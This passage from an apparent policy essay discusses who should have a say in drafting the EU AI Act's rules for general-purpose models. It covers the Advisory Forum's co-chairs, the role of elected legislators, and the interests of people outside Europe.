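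Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if a group must include everyone its decisions might possibly affect, it would have to include almost everyone in the world. No drafting process can do that, so organisations have to speak for most of these people. The EU has since built some of this representation into a standing body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum. In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The non-commercial co-chair comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. Non-commercial members now have an equal share in leading the Forum, which civil society lacked during the drafting, although the Forum only advises.

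Relying on elected bodies would involve fewer participants and better represent people who have no organisation to speak for them. Voters can remove an MEP who trades their safety for cheaper AI, but not a campaign group or a Chair. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's original proposal, so they have a strong claim to decide how far its duties extend. But they chose to leave the detail to a code, and voting on every test method would slow the work without making elected politicians better at judging the tests.

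People outside Europe fare very differently under these principles. The first line of the table gives a say to an American company that sells a model in France, because the AI Act binds it, but not to a nurse in Lagos. Yet if the model helps someone start an epidemic, the nurse may be in more danger than the company's managers. She also can't vote for the MEPs who wrote the Act, and her government may have little influence in Brussels.

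The nurse's claim is strong on measures against epidemics or cyberattacks, which can spread across borders, and weak on the form that European firms use to exchange documentation. Organisers could therefore invite non-European groups to comment on the safety chapter without requiring them to have an office in the EU. They need not give those groups a vote, since Europeans will pay for enforcement and their legislature can repeal the law. But a drafter who tells a European audience that a risk is acceptable should be able to defend that judgement to the nurse too.
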